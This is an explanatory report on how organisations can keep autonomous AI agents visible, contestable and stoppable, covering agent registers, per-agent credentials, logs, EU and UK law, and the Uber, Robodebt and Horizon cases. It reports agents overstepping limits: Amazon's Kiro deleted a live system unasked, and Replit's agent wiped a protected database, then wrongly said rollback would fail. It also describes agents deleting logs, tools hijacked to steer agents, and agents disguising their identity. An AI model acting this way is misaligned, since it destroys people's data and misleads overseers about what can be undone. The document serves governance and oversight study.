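# Accountability for autonomous software inside organisations, and the power to stop it

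## What autonomous software does in an organisation, and what it means to answer for it

Autonomous software chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Its newest form is the AI agent, which is built on an AI model and pursues a goal by using tools such as accounts, databases, browsers or payment systems. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, describes a team at Adobe that has an agent build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries. It also describes the self-driving company Nuro, which leaves research agents running overnight and reviews the results in the morning. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering made up nearly half of about a million agent actions, while customer service, sales and finance made up a few per cent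 each.

When an autonomous agent goes wrong, someone has to stop it, explain what happened and fix the problem. Organisations do not always decide who that is before they deploy the agent.

### From fixed program to agent

A fixed program follows instructions that its author wrote out in full. A payroll program computes the same deduction from the same salary every time, and if the sum is wrong, a programmer can find the faulty line. An automated process runs a series of such instructions without waiting for a person to start it, such as locking an account after three failed logins. It may run unattended for years, but people chose in advance everything it can do.

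An agent gets a goal and works out the steps. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro had to fix a defect in a cost-reporting tool of the company's cloud service. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) recounts that the agent deleted the live system without asking anyone, in order to rebuild it, and that customers in mainland China suffered a 13-hour outage. The agent came up with the deletion itself as a way to get rid of the defect; no programmer had scripted it.

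Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, makes a similar distinction between automated and autonomous cars. Cruise control is automated because it holds the speed while the driver stays in active control. A car is autonomous when it can make decisions without input from a driver.

The line between autonomous software and other software is not always clear. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, a summary by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert of a 2025 symposium at Oxford, describes a spectrum from the thermostat to the self-driving car. It uses four measures from the researchers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel: how independently a system acts, how much it can change in the world, how complicated its goals are, and how wide a range of tasks it handles. A thermostat needs nobody's approval and can do very little harm, so independence alone is a poor guide to danger.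 The danger is greater when an independent system also has access to a payment account.

When engineers call a system "autonomous", they mean only that it runs without a prompt at each step. For Kant, as Medsker and Virmani point out, autonomy was the capacity to give oneself moral law, and moral responsibility rested on it. An incident report that blames a failure on "autonomous behaviour" makes the software sound morally responsible and draws attention away from the people who set the agent's permissions.

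### A scale of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. The most convenient scale for AI agents is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user. The scale's five levels are named after the role left to the user.

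| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Proposes actions, or acts on a direct request | Decide every step |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan, take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Comment, request changes, pause |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone, and returns only when stuck or before a consequential action | Approve or refuse |
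| 5 | Observer | Runs until it finishes or someone intervenes | Read the activity log, use an emergency off-switch |

ARC adopts these levels but describes the observer as someone who can only monitor. This omits the original's off-switch, which is the only control left at level 5.

Feng and colleagues walk one example agent, with the same model, tools and request, through all five levels to show that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Anthropic's usage data fit this. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. The growth did not jump when new models came out, so better models cannot be the whole explanation. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on most of its plans,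 so that an automated check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones instead of the user being asked to approve each action. This change moved users who had never chosen a setting up the autonomy scale.

An autonomy level describes how a product is designed, but people may use it differently. Before the change, Claude Code users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but an approver who almost never refuses is close to being an observer. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They relied less on approving actions beforehand and more on interrupting the agent while it worked, which is effective only if they are watching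 and the interruption actually stops it.

### Can a computer be accountable?

People who object to giving software this much latitude often quote a line from IBM, "A computer can never be held accountable." On the same page, IBM concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision.

The line's attribution to IBM is plausible but unconfirmed. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes that the image first appeared online in February 2017, in a tweet whose author said it came from internal IBM training in 1979. The same person later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An archivist at IBM searched the collection several times and found nothing, but this proves little because branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive. On IBM's own website, Bonderud's *AI decision-making* now credits the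 line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979".

Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain conduct to someone entitled to ask, and to bear consequences. Much of the literature starts from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who in 2007 described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a supervisor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications that run on language models, adds the standards the forum applies and the process by which it calls the actor to explain. It treats accountability as absent if any of these elements is missing.

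Most software fails that test. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI or discuss anything with it, let alone sanction it. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, takes the opposite view, because a company can watch everything a computer does, pull it from service at once and reprogram it, none of which it could decently do to an employee. Masley argues that only social punishment is missing, and that punishment was only ever a means to better behaviour.

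Masley is right that machines are easier to correct, but people have to do the correcting, and they need a reason to do it. The machine's own explanation can also be worthless. An employee might give a false answer too, but could lose their job for it. In 2025 Jason Lemkin spent 12 days trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit, and on the ninth day the agent wiped a live database that he had told it not to touch. When he asked whether he could get the data back, the agent answered that a rollback would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data by hand.

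The premise of the IBM line, that a computer can't be held accountable, more or less holds. But it doesn't follow that a computer must never make a management decision, because managers answer every day for decisions they have delegated, and an organisation can answer for a decision it has delegated to software. The premise supports a narrower rule, that a computer should make a management decision only if some person or body answers for it. Even that rule is too weak if answering for a decision only means having one's name on a form. A manager who had no way of knowing what the agent did or of changing it can apologise for it but can't explain much.

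### Four words that come apart

Responsibility is a duty that someone holds in advance, such as watching a queue or checking a payment. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm or to suffer a penalty for it. Control is the practical ability to change or halt what a system does. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) places both responsibility and liability under accountability, but in real cases someone can have one of these four without the others.

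A person can be responsible for a system while having very little control over it. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as safety driver and was supposed to step in if needed. As Chesterman recounts, the car's software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed to brake hard, but emergency braking was switched off, and the system had no function for alerting her. Police concluded that she had most likely been watching a video. She had a brake pedal, but it gave little control to someone who got no warning and whose job involved hours of doing nothing.

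People can control what autonomous software does without being responsible for the results. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Employees talked the agent into steep discounts. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The customers steered the shop's prices but had no responsibility for its accounts.

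A company can be held liable even when it disclaims responsibility, as when a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong advice on fares. Accountability does not depend on liability. After the database loss, Replit's chief executive owed his customer an answer whether or not a court would have awarded damages, and he gave one by announcing that the company would separate test systems from live ones and improve its rollback.

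### Who controls what

In a hypothetical case, an online marketplace runs an agent that looks for fraud among its sellers. When the agent classifies a seller as fraudulent, it suspends the account and withholds the seller's payouts without an employee's approval. It works well for months. After an update, it begins to suspend 60 honest sellers an hour and withhold 400 euros from each, a total of 24,000 euros an hour. If the fault starts at six on a Friday evening and nobody notices until nine on Monday morning, the agent will have suspended 3,780 honest sellers and withheld about 1.5 million euros. But it also still catches real fraudsters, so switching it off would let more fraud go undetected.

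A chain of organisations and people stands behind the agent. The developer builds and trains the underlying AI model, and so shapes how the agent weighs evidence and when it asks for help. The developer sees little of what happens afterwards. Anthropic, for example, reports that it cannot reliably group a customer's separate requests into one session of agent activity, and that it may not see a later human review. The vendor packages the model into an agent product and sells it. It chooses the standing instructions, the available tools, the default permissions, what the log records and whether there is a pause button.

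The deployer, here the marketplace, gives the agent its task and access. It could have let the agent flag sellers and left suspension to staff, or capped the number of suspensions per hour. Medsker and Virmani note that Amazon required two people to approve certain changes by human engineers, but had not extended this rule to its agent. The last party is the employee, such as an analyst on the fraud team, who sets tasks, reads alerts and deals with complaints, using whatever controls the other parties have supplied.

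One company can fill several of these roles, as Amazon did when it both made Kiro and ran it. When different companies fill them, each has only part of the information. Gardhouse and colleagues, who study how the EU's AI Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers, argue that agents widen the gaps in what each of them knows. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, says that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability."

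### Visible, contestable, stoppable

For anyone in that chain to answer meaningfully for the agent, three conditions must hold. Control must be visible, so that people can tell that an agent is acting, what it did, and on whose authority. The agent's decisions must be contestable, so that the people affected can appeal to someone able to reverse them. The agent must also be stoppable, which requires someone with the technical means, authority and information to halt it in time.

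A stop button is useless until someone notices the fault. Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news report relaying CNBC, describes a drinks maker whose AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels, took them for an error signal and kept ordering more production. The company ended up with several hundred thousand surplus cans. Nothing had crashed, and presumably anyone who understood what was happening could have stopped it within minutes.

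An organisation can just as easily make the opposite mistake. Suppose the marketplace's analyst sees the jump in suspensions on Friday at seven, but only a director may halt the agent, and the director is on a plane. Sellers keep losing 24,000 euros an hour despite a perfect log. Whoever has the authority to halt the agent also needs a working switch, and the agent must not be able to alter it. Thoughtworks' *Real-world lessons in agentic authority and overreach* urges this precaution after agents in an OpenAI security test attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026.

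Halting the agent prevents further suspensions but doesn't help the 3,780 sellers already suspended. They need someone with the power to restore their accounts and release their money, and that reviewer needs the agent's record to tell honest sellers from fraudsters. Appeals cannot replace stopping the agent, because if staff can reinstate 20 sellers an hour while the agent suspends 60, the backlog grows by 40 every hour. But suspended sellers' complaints can alert the organisation to the problem long before Monday, provided that someone reads them over the weekend and is allowed to act on them.

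## Visible control: knowing which agents are acting and on whose authority

Visibility means that an organisation knows which agents exist, can trace each action to one particular agent, and can trace that agent to a person who authorised the work. It also means that outsiders, such as customers and website operators, can tell when they are dealing with an agent. To achieve this, the organisation needs a register of agents, separate credentials for each one, records of delegation and some form of disclosure. It also needs action logs, often called traces, whose usefulness depends on how well the names recorded in them identify who acted.

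### Finding the agents

An agent register is a list of the agents an organisation runs. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten AI governance practitioners, and nearly all wanted a list of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software. A register can also control access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five other cyber security agencies, advises organisations to refuse any agent or key missing from the register and to compare the register regularly with the agents actually running.

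That comparison matters because employees can create agents without telling anyone, as when a sales manager builds one inside the company's customer database. Nobody has a reliable figure for how common such unregistered agents are. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that 41% had discovered unknown agents more than once, although 68% were confident that they could monitor their agents. The security vendor Token Security commissioned the survey and benefits from alarming answers. AvePoint, another vendor, surveyed 750 business leaders, and IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports that 21.1% of organisations cannot account for unapproved agent activity. The 82% and 21.1% figures measure different things, since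 an organisation that searches hard will probably find an unknown agent at some point, and would then count towards the 82% but perhaps not the 21.1%.

Academic interviews are less alarming than the vendors' figures. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 32 people in 27 organisations, who described unapproved use of AI as widespread. But several rejected the idea that colleagues were running unapproved agents, and one said "It's just chat". The interviews are a useful check on the vendors' figures, but a weak one, because the interviewees held leadership and specialist roles and might not know about an agent that someone had built quietly.

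Software can find some of these agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a detector for Windows computers, tested on 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary workloads. Agents are hard to distinguish from harmless programs such as software installers, which also keep a connection open to a remote service and run commands. Two detection rules that relied on behaviour alone flagged every harmless lookalike. The new detector, which also checks which service a program connects to, flagged none of them. It found every agent in most runs, but it caught an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan in three, and it can't detect agents that run entirely in the cloud. A register therefore still depends on people reporting what they build. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) warns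 that heavy approval procedures lead people to hide their agents, and recommends making registration easier than avoiding it.

### One agent, one identity

Once an organisation knows which agents it has, it needs to know what each one did. Programs gain access to other systems by presenting a credential, such as a secret key. The Australian guidance recommends that every agent have its own credential, but sharing one is easier. Suppose the online marketplace from the previous section runs three agents, for fraud, refunds and seller support, and an administrator gives all three the same key to the seller database.

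1. Each agent sends the key with every request. The database checks that the key is valid and that its holder may suspend accounts. It does not check which program sent the request.
2. The database logs the time, the affected account and the name of the key. Entries from all three agents carry the same name.
3. On Friday evening, suspensions of honest sellers jump. The analyst can see which key was behind them, but that leaves three agents as suspects, plus anyone who has copied the key.
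4. The analyst tries to match the database's entries with the agents' own logs by time. If one agent keeps no log, or two agents acted in the same second, the match is a guess.
5. The analyst can cancel the key, but this cuts off refunds and seller support as well.

With three separate keys, the analyst would have had the answer at the second step.

Even with separate keys, hundreds of copies of an agent can run at once on the same credential, as *AI Identity* (2026) points out, so the log also has to identify the individual copy. A valid credential also doesn't show who is steering the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The log correctly attributes these actions to the purchasing agent, so the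 entries look legitimate and the attack takes longer to discover.

### From the agent back to a person

Many agents have no identity of their own and use an employee's. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports on data that the vendor Nudge Security collected from its customers. The agents in that data often ran with the access rights of whoever had built them, so the logs showed the employee and not the agent. An employee could then be blamed for the agent's actions, or blame the agent for their own. The agent may also keep its access after its creator moves to another job.

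*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a delegated credential that identifies both the person who granted the authority and the agent using it. The receiving system logs both.

Keeping this record gets harder when agents hand work to other agents. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent A that passes a task to an agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to fetch sensitive data from an outside service. The log shows B's request, but not that A started the task. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain. If an organisation can name the acting agent for each of 1,000 actions but can trace only 600 back to their origin, its score is 60%. *SARC* (2026) requires a coordinating agent's log to include the full authorisation details of each sub-agent's action, because a summary such as "the agent decided X" hides who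 was acting for whom.

Few organisations seem able to trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% could do so in all their systems. Tracing often fails between companies too. Each company logs its own agents, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that investigators can't join the logs unless the companies share a way of identifying agents.

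Some proposed systems make every agent in the chain add a cryptographic signature when it passes a task on. According to Surapani and colleagues, such signatures can prove that the holder of a key delegated authority, but not that a person intended the result. A manager who tells an agent to clear the refund backlog has authorised refunds, but may not have agreed to a single refund of 40,000 euros. More cryptography won't solve this problem. For consequential actions, the practical remedy is to have a person approve the specific step.

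### What outsiders can see

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to make their agents' activity as easy as possible for others to recognise, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. The best evidence on whether products support this is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an academic survey of 30 widely used agents.

The researchers began with 95 candidates, found with the help of AI search tools. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, plan towards complex goals, change things in its environment and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. It needed either high public interest or a company behind it that was worth at least $1 billion or prominent in AI safety and transparency initiatives. Seven of the researchers coded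 45 pieces of information about each agent, 1,350 in all, and a second person reviewed every entry. They used only public information and ran no tests of their own. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded in any form, and four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

| Finding | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No documented default practice of disclosing that it is an AI | 21 |
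| Publishes stable technical identifiers that websites can check | 7 |
| Presents itself to websites as an ordinary browser | 6 |
| Signs its web requests cryptographically | 1 |
| Provides detailed action traces with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Provides summarised reasoning without detailed traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only notices when users reach a limit | 12 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
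| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Has a safety document about the agent itself, beyond its underlying model | 4 |

These counts cover only what companies publish, which may be less than what they do. A business product could give paying customers detailed logs that aren't described in its public documentation. The Index is also ageing, since the latest edition, for 2025, covers products as they stood on 31 December 2025.

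OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is the only agent that signs its requests. The receiving website checks each signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. This proves which product sent the request, but not which customer was using the product.

Not every company accepts that an agent should identify itself. Perplexity, which makes an AI browser called Comet, argues that such assistants "work just like a human assistant" and so needn't obey the rules that websites set for automated crawlers. Amazon has threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity's argument is a reasonable one for letting agents in but a poor one for hiding them, since a shop can ask a human assistant who sent them. Vendors have a commercial reason to hide their agents, because a website that can recognise agents can also block them. Staufer and colleagues found that on business platforms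 the vendor generally leaves disclosure to the deployer. The marketplace would therefore have to tell its sellers that software had suspended them.

### Two million entries a day

Suppose the marketplace has every agent on the register with its own key, can trace every action to a person, and keeps a complete log. The log grows by two million entries a day. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each entry can read 5,760 in an eight-hour day, so reading them all would take about 350 reviewers. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can outpace human monitoring, and that much of what they log is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight.

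Reading a sample doesn't help much. When the fraud agent starts suspending 60 honest sellers an hour, the suspensions are scattered among roughly 83,000 other entries. An analyst who reads 500 random entries from that hour has about a 30% chance of seeing any of them, and they would look like any other suspension.

Counting suspensions works better. If the agent normally suspends ten sellers an hour, an automatic alert on the hourly total would catch the extra 60 almost at once. But an alert only catches problems that change a figure someone thought to track. If the update had made the agent suspend honest sellers instead of fraudsters, the total would have stayed the same, and the marketplace would have needed to track another figure, such as the share of suspensions that staff later reverse.

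A complete log therefore doesn't provide visible control if nobody can read it in time. It is still useful afterwards, because a single search on Monday can list every seller suspended since six on Friday. Many organisations can't trace an agent's actions that quickly. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a survey of more than 380 professionals by the vendor Salt Security, in which over six in ten believed they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what one agent had done the day before.

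The log also has to be protected from the agents. In another scenario from the Australian guidance, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs.

### Records and explanations

An entry might show that the fraud agent suspended seller 4412 at 18:07 after giving the seller a fraud score of 0.93, but it wouldn't show why an honest seller scored that high.

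The practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed often preferred "decision traces", which include the agent's written reasoning and tool use, to plain logs. These traces help with debugging, but the reasoning is model output and can be wrong, as the Replit agent's answer about the rollback was. Recording which inputs fed into each step gives stronger evidence. Surapani and colleagues describe a system that does this while the agent works, so that an investigator can find out what led to an action and rerun part of the task. A rerun isn't conclusive, because an agent may act differently when given the same prompt again. Someone at the marketplace still has to form a theory of what the update changed, test it on affected accounts and defend it to the sellers.

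### What to keep, and for how long

The more a log contains, the more harm it can do if it leaks. A full log of a support agent's work holds customers' messages and personal details, employees' instructions and sometimes credentials. Logs shared between companies can also reveal trade secrets. Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting sensitive fields, limiting who may read the log and for what purpose, and managing how long it is kept. They also discuss recording high-risk actions in full and only summarising low-risk ones. The marketplace could log the time, agent and authorising person for every action, but keep the underlying evidence only for suspensions and withheld payouts, until the time for appeals has passed. But if an action that looked harmless later turns out to matter, the marketplace will no longer have the details.

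The EU's AI Act sets a legal minimum for logging by high-risk systems, from the date its rules for them apply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) summarises Article 12 as requiring these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor their operation. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months.

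Many agents fall outside these rules. The high-risk category covers certain uses in fields such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. Even in those fields, the Act exempts systems that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks without materially influencing a decision, unless they profile people. An agent that ranks job applicants is probably covered, while one that orders stock for a drinks maker probably isn't. For covered systems, Surapani and colleagues argue that reconstructing the chain of authorisation becomes a legal obligation. This goes further than the wording of Article 12, which requires systems to record events but generally not who authorised them. The deployer's duty also covers only logs under its control. If the vendor hosts the agent and keeps the logs, the deployer needs a contract that gives it access to them.

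## Contestable control: the power of affected people to challenge a decision

The marketplace's log lets its staff work out why the fraud agent suspended seller 4412. The seller can't read that log or make anyone else read it, so they need another way to challenge the suspension.

### What a challenge needs

*Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024), a doctoral thesis on AI in city government, defines contestability as "openness and responsivity to dispute". For seller 4412, this means five things.

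1. Notice: the seller learns of the suspension, and that software decided it.
2. Reasons: the seller gets an explanation specific enough to answer. Nobody can rebut "suspicious activity", but a seller accused of not shipping twelve parcels can produce twelve delivery receipts.
3. A route: the seller knows where to complain, and can do so without a lawyer and before the money runs out.
4. A reviewer: someone looks at the seller's evidence and has the power to reverse the decision.
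5. Repair: the marketplace restores the account, releases the money and corrects the fraud record, so that the agent doesn't suspend the same seller again next week.

Transparency covers only notice and reasons. Internal review can leave the seller out. A quality team that rechecks a hundred suspensions a month may catch errors, but it never sees the delivery receipts. Sarra (2020) argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that the legal right to contest an automated decision is likewise more than a right to human intervention or to object to the result in general terms.

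Who may contest a decision also matters. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential agent action to be contestable, but chiefly by the person who delegated the task. At the marketplace, that person is an employee, not the seller, who has the most to lose.

Alfrink describes a system that lacked some of these parts at first. Amsterdam uses camera cars to read the number plates of parked cars and check whether the drivers have paid. The city realised only after the cars were on the road that some unpaid stops deserved an exemption, such as those made to unload at the kerb. It then added a human check of each detection and a web page where drivers can see the photographs and object.

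### Automated decisions in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance from an EU research project, adds that the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the outcome, and should consider any new information the person supplies.

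The word "solely" leaves a gap, because one company can compute a score and another can act on it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in its first interpretation of Article 22. A lender had refused someone a loan after a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. Boardman and Lölfing's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* explains that the court held that the agency itself makes an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on its scores. By the same reasoning, a vendor that sells fraud scores to the marketplace could fall under Article 22 if the marketplace relies heavily on those scores to suspend sellers.

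In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice strengthened the right to reasons in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A person may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, and a formula alone is not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed redrafting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let a company call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, have wavered. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council text that seemed to drop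 the change. A May 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), appears to restore the wording of a right while keeping the looser test of necessity. The Council has since agreed its position, but Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* notes that talks can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own. The original Article 22 applies until those talks finish.

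The UK has already replaced Article 22 with a looser version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone, provided that they tell the person, hear their side, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. The stricter approach now applies mainly to sensitive data, such as health records. On paper, a British seller can still challenge a decision in most of the same ways, but can no longer argue that software shouldn't have made it alone.

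Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by a decision that a deployer based on a high-risk AI system, if they believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most kinds of high-risk system. The deployer must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The article does not provide an appeal or a reviewer. In the summer of 2026 the EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems, and *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026) gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules but depends on their definition of high risk, so anyone who invokes it before that date faces an argument about whether it applies yet.

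The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, goes further on appeals. Under Article 20, all but the smallest platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision to remove their content or suspend their account. If the complaint is justified, the platform must reverse the decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

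### The Uber drivers

Uber's risk team used software to detect possible fraud by drivers, and closed a driver's account when two employees agreed, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first court case. Four drivers whose accounts were closed this way sued in Amsterdam. They lost on this point at first because two people had apparently made each decision.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view of three of the four cases. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* recounts that nobody had heard the drivers' side, and that Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court considered the reviews "only a symbolic act". The court also refused to let Uber withhold as a trade secret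 the information needed to explain a decision. Six months later a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not fully complying.

The ruling required Uber, which held all the records, to prove that its reviewers had done more than rubber-stamp the software's decision. The drivers could hardly have proved the opposite from outside the company.

In a companion ruling the same day, the court ordered Uber to disclose personal data and information about its automated systems to another group of drivers. Such information can be the only way to build a case. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, in a study for the European Trade Union Institute, tested the Commission's proposal against these rulings. They concluded that the proposal would have strengthened Uber's position, because the company could have resisted requests made to gather evidence for a dispute and defended automated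 fraud detection as necessary for its contracts.

Another EU law, a directive on platform work, has the opposite effect. It allows only a human being to decide to suspend or close a platform worker's account, and member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. Litigation against Uber also continues. The foundation WIE International has brought a collective claim that Uber breaches Article 22 by automatically setting pay and allocating trips.

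### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts with simple arithmetic, without AI. From 2015 the government took recipients' annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what they had reported earning each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. They truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the calculation made it look as if they had concealed A$500 in each of those fortnights, and the government demanded money back.

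Recipients then had to prove that they owed nothing, often with years-old payslips from employers that had since closed. If they didn't respond, the government relied on the average. It raised at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The royal commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention the problem.

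Some people appealed their Robodebt debts and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average alone could not establish a debt. The department didn't challenge those rulings in a higher court, where a judge's decision would have been public and binding. It accepted each loss and kept using averages for everyone else. The scheme didn't stop relying on averages until November 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court. People could therefore challenge a decision before a reviewer with the power to reverse it, but each reversal applied only to the person who had appealed.

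The government has refunded the money it collected. It paid a further A$112 million under a class-action settlement that the court approved in 2021, and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

### Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash they should have. Software errors sometimes made it report shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up the difference, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office brought around 700 of those prosecutions, so the organisation demanding the money was also the investigator and prosecutor. Thousands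 of other sub-postmasters covered the reported shortfalls with their own money.

Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, phoned the helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. In 2007 the High Court held that Castleton had to show that his accounts were wrong. He had no lawyer and no access to the system's internal records. He lost, and the costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

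Fujitsu staff knew more about Horizon than Castleton did. They knew of errors in the system and could alter branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office denied for years that this was possible. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had known of bugs and not told the courts. Many of the people convicted in Post Office prosecutions learned of that advice only in 2020. Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, concluded in July 2025 that some senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors. He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

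Challenging the Post Office was very expensive, even for those who won. In 2019 it settled with 555 sub-postmasters for £57.75 million, but about £46 million of that went on legal and funding costs. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. By autumn 2025 the government had paid more than £1.2 billion to about 9,000 claimants, and many claims were still open.

### The presumption that computers work

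English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. They extended this common-law presumption from mechanical devices to software. Until 2000, a statute required anyone who relied on computer evidence in a criminal trial to show that the machine had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It found the requirement burdensome and thought that most computer errors were immediately obvious or caused by faulty data entry.

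Horizon's errors were neither, and an AI agent's mistakes may be neither. An honest seller can get the same fraud score of 0.93 as a fraudster, even if every input to the score is correct.

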